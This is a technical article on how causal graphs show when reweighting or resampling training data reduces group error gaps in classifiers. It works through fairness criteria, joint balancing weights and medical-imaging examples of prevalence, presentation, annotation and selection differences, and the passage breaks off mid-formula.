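# Using causal graphs to decide whether rebalancing training data will make a model fairer

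## Group error, rebalancing and causal graphs: the basic terms

Rebalancing means changing a training set so that chosen categories appear in chosen proportions, either by giving some examples more weight than others or by sampling them at different rates. Developers often use it when a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) makes more mistakes on one group of people than on another. For example, a hospital might rebalance its training data and retrain its diagnostic model after finding that the model misses a disease more often in women than in men. Rebalancing takes little effort and works with almost any kind of model. It sometimes narrows the gap between groups, but sometimes it changes nothing or does harm.

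The harm can be hard to spot. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a population in which 13.5% of a minority group had a condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. The minority made up one fifth of the data. They trained classifiers with and without a standard set of balancing weights. The weights narrowed the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases, but roughly three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, while overall accuracy barely changed.

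Whether rebalancing helps depends largely on how the gap arose. A developer can set out their view of the cause before training anything by drawing a causal graph, a diagram of how variables influence one another.

### Measuring the gap

X denotes the inputs a model receives, Y the recorded label it should predict, Ŷ its prediction, and A the attribute that defines the groups. Group error is the model's error rate measured separately within each group, such as women and men. The average error rate doesn't show differences between groups. For example, a model with 5% error on nine-tenths of the data and 40% error on the rest has an average error of only 8.5%.

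Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Researchers who use this measure often define groups by combining attribute and label, such as blond men or dark-haired women. Each combination is one cell in a table of Y against A, and the word "cell" distinguishes it from the groups defined by A alone. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test on income data in which ordinary training reached 55% accuracy on average and 8% in the worst group. One group in that test, Black people earning more than $50,000, made up about 1% of the data.

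One response is to train a model to minimise the largest of the groups' losses instead of the average loss. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) studied this method, called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It failed at first on large neural networks because such a network can fit its training data perfectly. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, and the gap between groups appears only on new data. Group DRO worked once Sagawa and Hashimoto added stronger regularisation, meaning penalties or early stopping that keep a network from fitting the training set too closely.

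Fairness research has its own criteria, each of which is a statement of statistical independence. The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

Demographic parity, Ŷ ⟂ A, requires the model to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to it. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, if the groups repay loans at different rates, the criterion rules out a perfect predictor.

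"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposed equalized odds, which requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of group A given the true label Y (Ŷ ⟂ A | Y). For a yes-or-no label, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A perfect predictor always meets this condition. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group.

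Predictive parity conditions on the prediction instead of the true outcome. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in each group: P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=0) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=1). In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) use a stronger version that also covers negative predictions: Y ⟂ A | f(X), where f(X) is the model's output.

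These criteria can conflict. A model that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people in both groups satisfies equalized odds. But if half of the first group and a fifth of the second have the disease, 80% of positive predictions are correct in the first group and only 50% in the second, so the model violates predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows that when the groups' base rates differ, an imperfect model that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal false positive or false negative rates. The paper's example is COMPAS, a score used to predict whether offenders will reoffend, which approximately satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above but had markedly different error rates between groups. So it makes little sense to ask whether rebalancing "makes a model fairer" without naming the measure.

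### Group, class and joint balancing

Group balancing weights or samples the data so that each value of A is equally common. Class balancing does the same for each value of Y. Neither one, in general, breaks the association between the two. Joint balancing does, by giving each example the weight

w(y, a) = P(Y=y) P(A=a) / P(Y=y, A=a),

where P is the original training distribution. The numerator is the share of the data that the cell would have if label and attribute were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually has.

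*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) works this through for ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants succeeded, so if sex and success were unrelated, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. Unsuccessful women get 0.67, successful men 0.75, and the one unsuccessful man 2. After weighting, each sex has the equivalent of three successes and two failures. Kamiran and Calders had in mind records of discriminatory decisions, where a developer wants to remove the association between sex and outcome.

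In terms of distributions, joint balancing replaces P with a new distribution Q:

Q(X, Y, A) = P(X | Y, A) P(Y) P(A).

Weighting changes only the sizes of the cells. The distribution of inputs within each cell, P(X | Y, A), stays the same. Weighting cannot add examples to an empty cell, so the formula is undefined there.

A more lopsided hypothetical dataset shows how the three kinds of balancing differ. It has 10,000 examples, 5,000 from each group. The label is Y=0 for 95% of group A=0 but only 10% of group A=1. Over the whole dataset, P(Y=0) is therefore 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525, and P(Y=1) is 0.475. The joint weight simplifies to P(Y) / P(Y | A) because P(A) cancels.

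| Cell | Examples | Joint weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=0, Y=0 | 4,750 | 0.525 / 0.95 ≈ 0.55 | 2,625 |
| A=0, Y=1 | 250 | 0.475 / 0.05 = 9.5 | 2,375 |
| A=1, Y=0 | 500 | 0.525 / 0.10 = 5.25 | 2,625 |
| A=1, Y=1 | 4,500 | 0.475 / 0.90 ≈ 0.53 | 2,375 |

Both groups now have 52.5% of their weight on Y=0, so knowing the group no longer helps predict the label. Group balancing would change nothing here because the groups are already the same size. Every example would get a weight of 1, and the groups' shares of Y=0 would stay at 95% and 10%. Class balancing would change little. It would multiply the weights of Y=0 examples by about 0.95 and those of Y=1 examples by about 1.05, which would move the shares to 94.5% and 9.1%. It would also make the groups slightly unequal in size, at 47.9% and 52.1% of the total weight. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing one variable can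 push the other further from an even split.

The association matters because a model can achieve high accuracy on the original data by inferring A from the input and ignoring everything else, predicting Y=0 for group 0 and Y=1 for group 1. Such a model is right 92.5% of the time, with group errors of 5% and 10%, but it gets every example in the two small cells wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, counted over cells, is therefore zero, and it violates equalized odds as badly as a model can. On the jointly balanced data, the same rule is right exactly half the time, so training no longer rewards it.

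Developers can do joint balancing by subsampling, which discards examples from the over-represented cells, or by upsampling, which repeats examples from the under-represented ones. They can also draw a new training set with probabilities proportional to the weights, or keep the data unchanged and multiply each example's loss by its weight. All four methods target a distribution in which Y and A are independent, but with finite data and large networks they can give different models. A common shortcut is to make all four cells the same size, which also fixes the label split at 50–50. In the example above, subsampling to equal cells would keep 250 examples from each cell and discard the other 9,000.

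Joint balancing also removes the conflict between fairness measures, but only within the balanced data. When Y and A are independent, the base rates are equal across groups, and Schrouff and colleagues show that a model satisfying equalized odds on Q then also satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity on Q. The finished model is used on patients or applicants from a population where base rates may still differ between groups.

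### Two early results

By 2021 researchers had a growing number of elaborate methods for raising worst-group accuracy. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested how much these methods improved on plain balancing. They used four standard benchmarks, all with a strong association between label and attribute. In CelebA, for instance, where the task is to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, 24% of the women are blond and 2% of the men. The paper defines a "group" as a combination of class and attribute, so its group balancing equalises the cells and is a form of joint balancing in the terms used here.

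Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.5%, averaged over the four benchmarks. Equalising the cells raised this to 78.4% with weighted sampling and 78.8% with subsampling. Group DRO scored 80.5%, but its lead came from one benchmark, MultiNLI, a test of judging how one sentence relates to another, where it finished 8.4 points ahead of the next method. On the other three benchmarks, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and subsampling trained about seven times faster. Class balancing by weighted sampling, which needs no attribute labels in training, reached 76.2%. Idrissi and colleagues stress that every method relied on attribute labels in a validation set to choose the best version of the model, and that without them the averages fell by 10 to 24 points.

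Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had found much worse results in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They used COCO, a set of photographs labelled with the objects in them, and imSitu, whose photographs are labelled with activities. They subsampled both until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women. Then they trained a separate classifier to guess the gender of the person in each picture, first from the true labels and then from the outputs of the object or activity model. If gender can be guessed more accurately from the outputs than from the labels, the model has amplified the association. To make the comparison fair, they added random errors to the true labels until these were only as accurate as the model's outputs.

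On COCO, balancing had the intended effect on the true labels, lowering the guesser's accuracy with them from 67.7% to 53.2%, close to chance. When the guesser used the model's outputs instead, its accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 63.2%. Balancing did not reduce amplification, which is the gap between the guesser's accuracy with the outputs and its accuracy with equally noisy labels. Amplification rose from 9.93 to 10.37 points on COCO and from 20.47 to 21.63 points on imSitu.

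The two papers measured different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. Idrissi and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst cell. Wang and colleagues measured how much a model's outputs reveal gender, which is not an error rate, and a model could do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. The explanation Wang and colleagues offered is still relevant to both. Suppose a dataset shows men and women cooking equally often, and that children, who are not labelled, tend to appear in cooking pictures. A model may then treat a child as a sign of cooking. Across all the pictures, children appear more often with women than with men, so the model will predict cooking too often for women. Wang and colleagues proposed this as a likely cause but did not test it separately. If they are right, the problem comes from a third variable that weights computed from Y and A do not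 account for, and finding such variables requires thinking about how the pictures came to look as they do.

### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. Following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. The causal Markov assumption connects the graph to data. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) state it in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it implies an independence that data could refute, whereas an arrow only allows two variables to be associated.

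Reading a graph comes down to knowing how three variables in a row behave.

In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. For example, rain wets the road, and the wet road lengthens braking distances. Rain and braking distance are correlated, but someone who already knows how wet the road is can't predict braking distance any better by learning whether it rained.

A common cause also produces an association between things that do not affect each other. Hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and the number of burglaries, so the two rise and fall together over the year. Among days of the same temperature, the association disappears.

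A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, one from each of two causes. Selecting data by the collider's value can create an association between those causes even if they are unrelated. For example, suppose a car fails to start only if its battery is dead or its tank is empty, and each fault independently affects one car in ten. The probability of a dead battery is 10% among all cars and about 53% among those that will not start. Among cars that will not start but have fuel, it is 100%, because a dead battery is the only remaining explanation.

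In general, a graph implies that two variables are independent given a set of others if every path between them is blocked. A path can follow arrows in either direction. It is blocked if it runs through a chain whose middle variable is in the set, a common cause that is in the set, or a collider when neither the collider nor anything it influences is in the set.

Schölkopf and colleagues used causal graphs to distinguish causal from anti-causal tasks, a difference that matters a good deal for rebalancing. In a causal task, the informative features cause the label. For example, when a model predicts whether readers will rate a product review as helpful, the text influences the rating. In an anti-causal task, the label, or the condition it records, causes the features, so the model predicts a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits,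 where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the marks on the page. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, hold that most machine learning tasks are anti-causal.

To apply this to balancing, Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into three parts. In a model that identifies animals in wildlife photographs, for example, the attribute A could be the type of landscape. X_core is tied only to the label, like the animal itself. X_attr is tied only to the attribute, like the snow or grass in the background. X_mix depends on both, like the colour of a bear's fur, which depends on its species and where it lives. The graph can treat these parts as distinct variables even though the model receives only pixels and can rarely separate them.

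Now suppose that label and attribute go together only because some unrecorded factor U influences both, and leave X_mix aside. If the task is anti-causal, the path from the core features to the attribute is

X_core ← Y ← U → A.

Y sits in the middle of a chain, so X_core and A are associated in the data as a whole but independent among examples with the same label: X_core ⟂ A | Y. If the task is causal, a single arrow changes direction:

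X_core → Y ← U → A.

Y is now a collider, so the independences are reversed. X_core and A are independent in the data as a whole but become associated once the label is known. With reviews, U might be the product's popularity, and A whether the text mentions a famous brand. Popular products attract more readers, so their reviews get more "helpful" votes regardless of how well they are written. Among reviews that earned such votes, one about an obscure product probably earned them by being well written, so within that set, well-written reviews are less likely to mention a famous brand.

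Joint balancing computes its weights from Y and A, so its effect on X_core depends on which of these two graphs is correct. Schrouff and colleagues start from this difference to derive the conditions under which balancing works.

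## What reweighting changes for each cause of a group difference

For any causal graph, weights affect a model only by changing the distribution it learns from. Their effect is clearest when we compare the ideal predictor before and after weighting. For common training losses such as cross-entropy, the ideal predictor outputs the probability of the label given the input, which is P(y | x) on the original data and Q(y | x) on the weighted data. Real models fall short of this ideal, but the comparison shows how the weights tend to change their predictions.

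### Group weights and the ideal predictor

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the unweighted prediction as an average over groups:

P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | x, a) P(a | x).

Here P(y | x, a) is the input-to-label mapping within group a, and P(a | x) is the probability that a person with input x belongs to that group. If 30% of the people whose scans look like x are women, the women's mapping has a weight of 30% in the average at x.

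Now give every member of group a the weight w(a). The weighted distribution is proportional to w(a) P(x, y, a). Summing this over groups, and dividing by its sum over groups and labels, gives

Q(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | x, a) w(a) P(a | x) / Σ_a w(a) P(a | x).

The mappings within the groups are the same as before, and only their shares of the average have changed. These shares have to depend on x. In research on combining predictors from several data sources, *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) shows that no fixed set of shares works well even in very simple problems, but that an average whose shares vary with x does.

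With two groups, the effect of the weights is a product of two differences:

Q(y | x) − P(y | x) = [P(y | x, A=1) − P(y | x, A=0)] × [Q(A=1 | x) − P(A=1 | x)].

If either difference is zero, the weights change nothing. The first is zero when both groups have the same input-to-label mapping. The two numbers being averaged are then equal, so the groups' shares don't affect the result. The second is zero when the input completely identifies the group, because P(A=1 | x) is then already 0 or 1 and no positive weight can change it.

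Most inputs fall in between. Suppose group 1 makes up 20% of the data and group balancing raises it to 50%. This multiplies the odds that any given input comes from group 1 by four. (The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p).) If an input holds no clue about the group, the probability of group 1 rises from 20% to 50%, so the prediction can change a lot. If the probability of group 1 given the input is already 99%, it rises only to 99.7%, so the prediction barely changes.

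### Joint weights and the odds within each group

Joint weights also depend on the label, so they change the mapping inside each group. For a yes-or-no label, the joint weight P(Y) / P(Y | A) gives

odds_Q(Y=1 | x, a) = odds_P(Y=1 | x, a) × odds_P(Y=1) / odds_P(Y=1 | a).

The last part of the formula, the overall odds divided by the group's odds, is the same for every x, so joint balancing multiplies all the odds in a group by one constant. The constant is above 1 if positive labels are rarer in the group than overall, and below 1 if they are more common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same kind of rescaling for a classifier used on a population with different class frequencies from its training data. Joint balancing applies it to each group separately, as if every group had the overall class frequencies.

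In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, the minority's prevalence is 13.5%, compared with 10.7% overall, so its constant is about 0.77. The majority's is about 1.08. If a model can tell the groups apart, balancing lowers the ideal prediction for a minority patient with a true probability of 55% to 48%, below the usual cut-off of 50%. A majority patient at 49% moves up to 51%. The minority had about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. The pattern held for all six kinds of classifier tested, from logistic regression to neural networks.

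If label and group are already independent in the data, every joint weight equals 1 and joint balancing does nothing.

### Differences in prevalence

Whether any of these changes is an improvement depends on why the groups' mappings differ. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describe three kinds of cause in medical imaging: differences in prevalence, in presentation and in annotation. They start from a graph in which the group plays no part in the disease:

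Y ← Y* → X_core and A → X_attr.

The true condition, Y*, produces both the visible signs of disease, X_core, and the recorded label, Y. The group, A, produces image features unrelated to the disease, X_attr, such as skin colour. Someone who knows X_core learns nothing more about the label from X_attr. Each of the three causes of a group difference adds an arrow out of A. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for each cause.

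A difference in prevalence adds the arrow A → Y*. One group has the condition more often:

P(Y* | A=0) ≠ P(Y* | A=1).

In one example from *No Fair Lunch*, a model predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and age raises the risk of the disease. In another, a model predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. Patients of different races have unequal access to the dermatology clinics that supply the data, so the recorded prevalence differs by race.

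Joint balancing fits this graph well. The disease looks the same in both groups, so if the labels are accurate, Bayes' theorem gives

odds(Y=1 | x, a) = [P(X_core | Y=1) / P(X_core | Y=0)] × odds(Y=1 | a).

The first factor measures how strongly the visible signs indicate disease, and it is the same in both groups. Joint balancing replaces the second factor with the overall odds, so two patients with the same visible signs get the same prediction regardless of group. Group balancing leaves the two mappings different and changes predictions only where the image leaves some doubt about the patient's group.

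Removing the difference is a mistake if it is real and will persist when hospitals use the model. An older patient has a higher risk of Alzheimer's than a younger one with an equally ambiguous scan, and joint balancing by age would discard that information. *No Fair Lunch* recommends ordinary training in such cases, and even giving the model the patient's age if it cannot be inferred from the image. For the skin lesions, where unequal access distorted the data, resampling is a sound remedy in theory. Jones, Castro and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used and asking whether the arrow would still be there.

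Often nobody knows what caused a group difference. According to *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), 18.3% of Black patients in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, have the label for an enlarged heart, compared with 12.9% of Asian patients and 11.5% of White patients. The percentages alone don't show why the rates differ. Joint balancing by race would cut a Black patient's predicted odds by 42% relative to those of a White patient. This would cause missed cases among Black patients if the gap reflects a real difference in disease, but it might remove an artefact if the gap comes from the way hospitals chose patients for X-rays.

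### Differences in presentation

Groups can also have the same condition equally often but show it differently. The group then has an arrow into the disease features themselves, which makes them entangled features:

Y* → X_mix ← A, with P(X_mix | Y*, A=0) ≠ P(X_mix | Y*, A=1).

Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. Medical practice can have a similar effect. If doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound earlier than doctors in another, the same disease will look less advanced in the first region's scans.

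If the groups differ only in presentation, with the same prevalence and accurate labels, Y and A are already independent, so joint balancing gives every example a weight of 1 and changes nothing. If prevalence also differs, the weights multiply a group's odds by a constant, but a difference in presentation changes the odds by an amount that varies from image to image, so they cannot correct it.

Group balancing helps one group at the other's expense. Suppose 20% of the people in each group have a tumour, and a dense patch appears on 60% of the scans that contain one. On scans without a tumour, the patch appears 10% of the time in group 0 and 40% of the time in group 1, whose tissue is denser. A patch then means a 60% chance of a tumour in group 0 and a 27% chance in group 1. If group 1 makes up 20% of the data and nothing else in the scan indicates the group, the ideal predictor gives everyone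 with a patch a 48% chance of a tumour. Group balancing lowers this to 38%, which is closer to the true figure for group 1 and further from it for group 0. No choice of weights can produce both 60% and 27%, because the model gives the same output for the same input. Giving the model the patient's group, or an image that distinguishes tumours from dense tissue, would solve the problem.

Balancing the data did little to remove such a difference in a study of breast MRI scans. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained a model to outline tumours, using 349 patients from each of three age groups. They scored its outlines by their overlap with outlines drawn by experts, where 1 is a perfect match. The model averaged 0.730 on patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 on those aged 55 or over, although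 the groups were the same size. When they then gave each age group the same mix of 143 easy cases and 206 hard ones, the gap fell from 0.040 to 0.036.

Parikh and colleagues conclude that the younger patients' scans are qualitatively harder to learn from, and that the number of hard cases is not the problem. The younger patients' tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, which fits this explanation. But the evidence is indirect, because they graded difficulty by how well an existing automatic tool had outlined each tumour, and two cases with the same grade may be hard for different reasons.

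In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues know of no general remedy for unwanted differences in presentation apart from collecting better data. When the difference is biological, they recommend ordinary training and point out that the disease may be harder to detect in one group. In that case, unequal error rates are weak evidence of a fault in the model.

### Differences in annotation

In the third mechanism, the arrow runs from the group to the recorded label, A → Y. People with the same true condition get different labels:

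P(Y | Y*, A=0) ≠ P(Y | Y*, A=1).

Developers of large medical datasets often use software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports. *No Fair Lunch* describes a language model that does this more accurately in English than in Spanish, so patients in Spanish-speaking areas get worse labels. Other differences in labelling are deliberate. Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis, so they may give different diagnoses to two patients with the same scan because one is much older.

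A worked case shows how group balancing can make biased labels do more damage. Take an input x for which the true probability of disease is 0.8 in both groups. Group 0 has accurate labels. In group 1, a quarter of the people with the disease have a negative label, so only 60% of the labels at x are positive. Group 1 makes up 20% of the data, and x holds no clue about the group. The ideal predictor gives

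0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76.

After group balancing, it gives

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70.

The prediction is now further from the truth for everyone, including the group the developer wanted to help. Setting group 1's weight to zero would give the correct prediction of 0.8, at least with unlimited data. If x did identify the group, the model would predict 0.8 for group 0 and 0.6 for group 1 with any positive group weights.

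The arithmetic uses only the recorded labels, so it would be the same if group 1's labels were accurate and its true probability were 0.6. Balancing would then lower group 1's error from 0.16 to 0.10 and raise group 0's from 0.04 to 0.10, a trade-off many developers would accept. Whether balancing hurts everyone or helps the smaller group depends on whether group 1's labels are accurate, which the training data do not show.

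Joint balancing can partly correct the bias that arises when records undercount one group's cases. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. Clinics in the United States screen mothers from ethnic and racial minorities less often, so the records may miss more of their cases. Depression then appears less common among these mothers, and joint weights raise their predicted risk. Ionescu and colleagues expect this to correct the bias partially, but they simulated only accurate labels.

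The odds formula shows why the correction is partial and why it falls furthest short for the patients most likely to be ill. Suppose 20% of each group truly has the condition, so that 15% of group 1 has a positive label. Joint weights multiply group 1's odds by 1.33. For a patient with a true probability of 0.1, a full correction would multiply the odds by 1.37, so the weights come close. For the patient with a true probability of 0.8, a full correction would multiply the odds by 2.67. With the weights, a model that can identify the group raises its prediction for that patient from 0.60 to only 0.67, instead of 0.80.

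Parikh and colleagues measured how poor labels affected their tumour model. The dataset included outlines from experts and from an automatic tool, which produced good outlines for the younger patients only about 70% as often as for the older ones. When the team trained the model on the tool's outlines and scored the results against the experts', the age gap widened from 0.040 to 0.066, even though the age groups were still the same size. *No Fair Lunch* suggests relabelling the data under one consistent policy, because statistical corrections need strong assumptions about how the errors arose.

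### Selection into the dataset

A fourth cause is selection into the dataset. In a causal graph, a selection variable S equals 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, with arrows into it from whatever affects a person's chances of inclusion. If S is a collider, using only records with S=1 can create an association between the group and the disease, its visible features or its label. Selection can therefore look like any of the other three causes, as it does in the skin-lesion example.

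Unlike differences in presentation or annotation, selection is something weights can undo completely, under two conditions. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, state them as follows. First, selection must depend only on a known set of variables U, so that (X, Y) ⟂ S | U. Second, every combination of values that occurs in the population must have some chance of appearing in the dataset. The correct weight is then

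w(U) = P(U) / P(U | S=1),

where P, in this formula only, stands for the population the model will serve.

Suppose 30% of a region's patients live in the countryside. The dataset includes one in five of them and three in five urban patients, so rural patients make up only 12.5% of the records. The formula gives rural patients a weight of 2.4 and urban patients a weight of 0.8, which restores the 30% share. If selection depends only on where patients live, the relation between input and label within each group is the same in the dataset as in the region. Only the group shares are wrong, and group weights can correct those. Ordinary group balancing would instead set the rural share to 50%, because it uses no information about the population.

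Now suppose rural patients with malignant lesions are twice as likely to travel to the clinic as those with harmless ones. If 10% of rural lesions are malignant, 18% of the rural lesions in the dataset will be. Weighting by place leaves that figure at 18%, because selection now depends on the disease as well as on place.

Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, give the general rule that a conditional probability P(y | t) can be recovered from the selected data alone only if Y ⟂ S | T. This rules out recovery whenever the label has an arrow into S. Their main example is a classic study of women's earnings, in which wages are recorded only for women who work. A woman's decision to work depends on the lowest wage she would accept, which nobody recorded and may be related to what she could earn. Outside data can sometimes help. If a cancer registry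 gave the true rate of malignant lesions in the countryside, a developer could compute weights from place and label together.

The second condition fails when a cell is empty. *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information* (2023) derives the same kind of weight and requires the probability of selection to be above zero everywhere. If no rural patients reach the clinic, there are no rural records to reweight. A nearly empty cell is also a problem. If 0.2% of rural patients and 60% of urban ones were in the dataset, each rural record would count as much as 300 urban ones, and the model's predictions for rural patients would depend on very few people. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites work showing that errors from weighting can become too large when selection is strong.

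Liu and colleagues consider the usual assumptions unrealistic for medical data. Developers rarely know everything that influences whether a patient ends up in a hospital's records, and population data typically cover only a few basic variables, such as age, sex and income. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate how badly a model might perform in the wider population, without trying to correct its training data.

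### How well the input identifies the group

Group weights don't change the ideal predictor if the input identifies the group, but can change it a lot if it does not. Real images vary widely in how well they identify the group. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) measured this for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. It defines subgroup separability as how well a classifier can predict group membership from the image, and measures it by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

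| Images | Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Retina (PAPILA) | Sex | 0.642 |
| Skin (HAM10000) | Sex | 0.723 |
| Skin (HAM10000) | Age | 0.803 |
| Retina (PAPILA) | Age | 0.812 |
| Skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | Skin type | 0.891 |
| Chest X-ray (CheXpert, MIMIC) | Age | 0.920, 0.930 |
| Chest X-ray (CheXpert, MIMIC) | Race | 0.936, 0.951 |
| Chest X-ray (CheXpert, MIMIC) | Sex | 0.980, 0.986 |

They then created a difference in annotation by relabelling a random 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative in each dataset. They trained ten models on these labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on the original labels. For the five combinations with an AUC below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability increased, and the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was sex in MIMIC, where accuracy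 fell in both groups. Jones and colleagues think the model had learned a separate mapping for each sex, which left it with less data for each.

The averaging formula predicts that mislabelling in a group the model can't identify should make predictions slightly worse for everyone. The harm may have been too small to show up in accuracy, which changes only when a prediction crosses the cut-off. Suppose the mislabelled group is 20% of the data and its labels miss a quarter of positives. If the model can identify the group, patients in it with a true probability between 50% and 67% get predictions below a 50% cut-off. If it can't, this happens only to patients between 50% and 53%, but in both groups.

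The threshold of 0.9 calls for some caution because all five combinations below it use retina or skin images, and all six above it use chest X-rays. Some other property of chest X-rays, or of those two datasets, could have produced the same pattern. The lack of significant harm in PAPILA is weak evidence that there was none, because it was the smallest dataset.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this problem by using one set of images throughout. Their models classified mammograms as showing dense or non-dense tissue. They defined groups either by scanner manufacturer, which a classifier could identify perfectly, or by random assignment, which it could not identify at all. In one group at a time, they took 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories and relabelled their images as non-dense.

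When the affected group was images from Fujifilm scanners, which made up 2.7% of the dataset, the model's detection rate for dense mammograms fell from 92% to 75% in that group and hardly changed for other manufacturers. When the affected group was a random third of the dataset, detection stayed at about 91% for everyone. Stanley and colleagues set the cut-off for these models using correct labels. When they used labels with the same errors instead, detection fell to about 83% in all three random groups. Balancing the two classes in every training batch did not prevent the harm.

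The two studies suggest that group balancing is a poor remedy for biased labels, whether or not the model can identify the group. If the model can identify the group, the harm stays within the mislabelled group, and changing the group weights does not reduce that harm. Otherwise, the correctly labelled majority dilutes the label errors, and giving the mislabelled group more weight undoes some of that dilution.

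Recent measurements show that many medical images fall between these extremes. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients and 25 organs. Sex was the easiest attribute to predict, with an average AUC across organs of 0.828, compared with 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for self-reported race. The AUC for sex ranged from 0.594 in the pancreas to 0.970 in the stomach. The highest values for the other attributes were 0.882 for age group, in breast tissue, and 0.793 for race, in skin. The figures for age and race are averages over several categories, so they are not strictly comparable with those for the two-group splits in the table. The results also come from only one kind of model, and a better one might identify the groups more reliably.

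Chen and colleagues also balanced the demographic categories when training models to predict them. The average AUC fell by 0.006 for sex, 0.007 for age group and 0.018 for race. The formula for group weights suggests why balancing barely made the groups harder to tell apart. With two groups, weighting multiplies every image's odds of belonging to a given group by the same constant. This does not change how the images rank, and AUC depends only on that ranking.

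## Conditions under which joint balancing works

Joint balancing works, at least for the ideal predictor, if two conditions hold. First, among examples with the same label, the features that identify the label do not vary with the attribute. Second, once balancing has made the label and attribute independent, the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what those features provide. Schrouff and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor on the balanced data then performs equally well however strongly the label and attribute are associated in deployment. They build on a result that Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) proved for a single anti-causal graph in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*.

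### The three parts of the input

Both conditions refer to the split of the input into X_core, X_attr and X_mix. A path is causal if all its arrows point the same way. X_core has a causal path to or from the label but none to or from the attribute. X_attr has a causal path to or from the attribute but none to or from the label. X_mix has causal paths to or from both. In the wildlife photographs, X_core was the animal itself, X_attr was the background and X_mix was the fur colour.

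The split comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which studied text classifiers. Veitch and colleagues call it a "herculean task" to list everything in a text that might matter, such as topic, tone and writing quality, and draw arrows for each item. With the split, a developer only has to decide how each of the three parts relates to the label and the attribute, and doesn't need to know which words or pixels belong to each part.

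The model must still be able to recover X_core from the whole input, X. Makar and colleagues assume that some function maps X to X_core, even if nobody knows what it is. Photographs in which deep snow hides half the animal would violate this assumption, because which parts of the animal are visible would depend on the landscape.

### Correlation shifts

The result covers one kind of change between training and use. In a correlation shift, label and attribute go together more or less strongly than before, and everything else stays the same. The possible distributions are

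P'(X, Y, A) = P(X | Y, A) P'(A | Y) P(Y),

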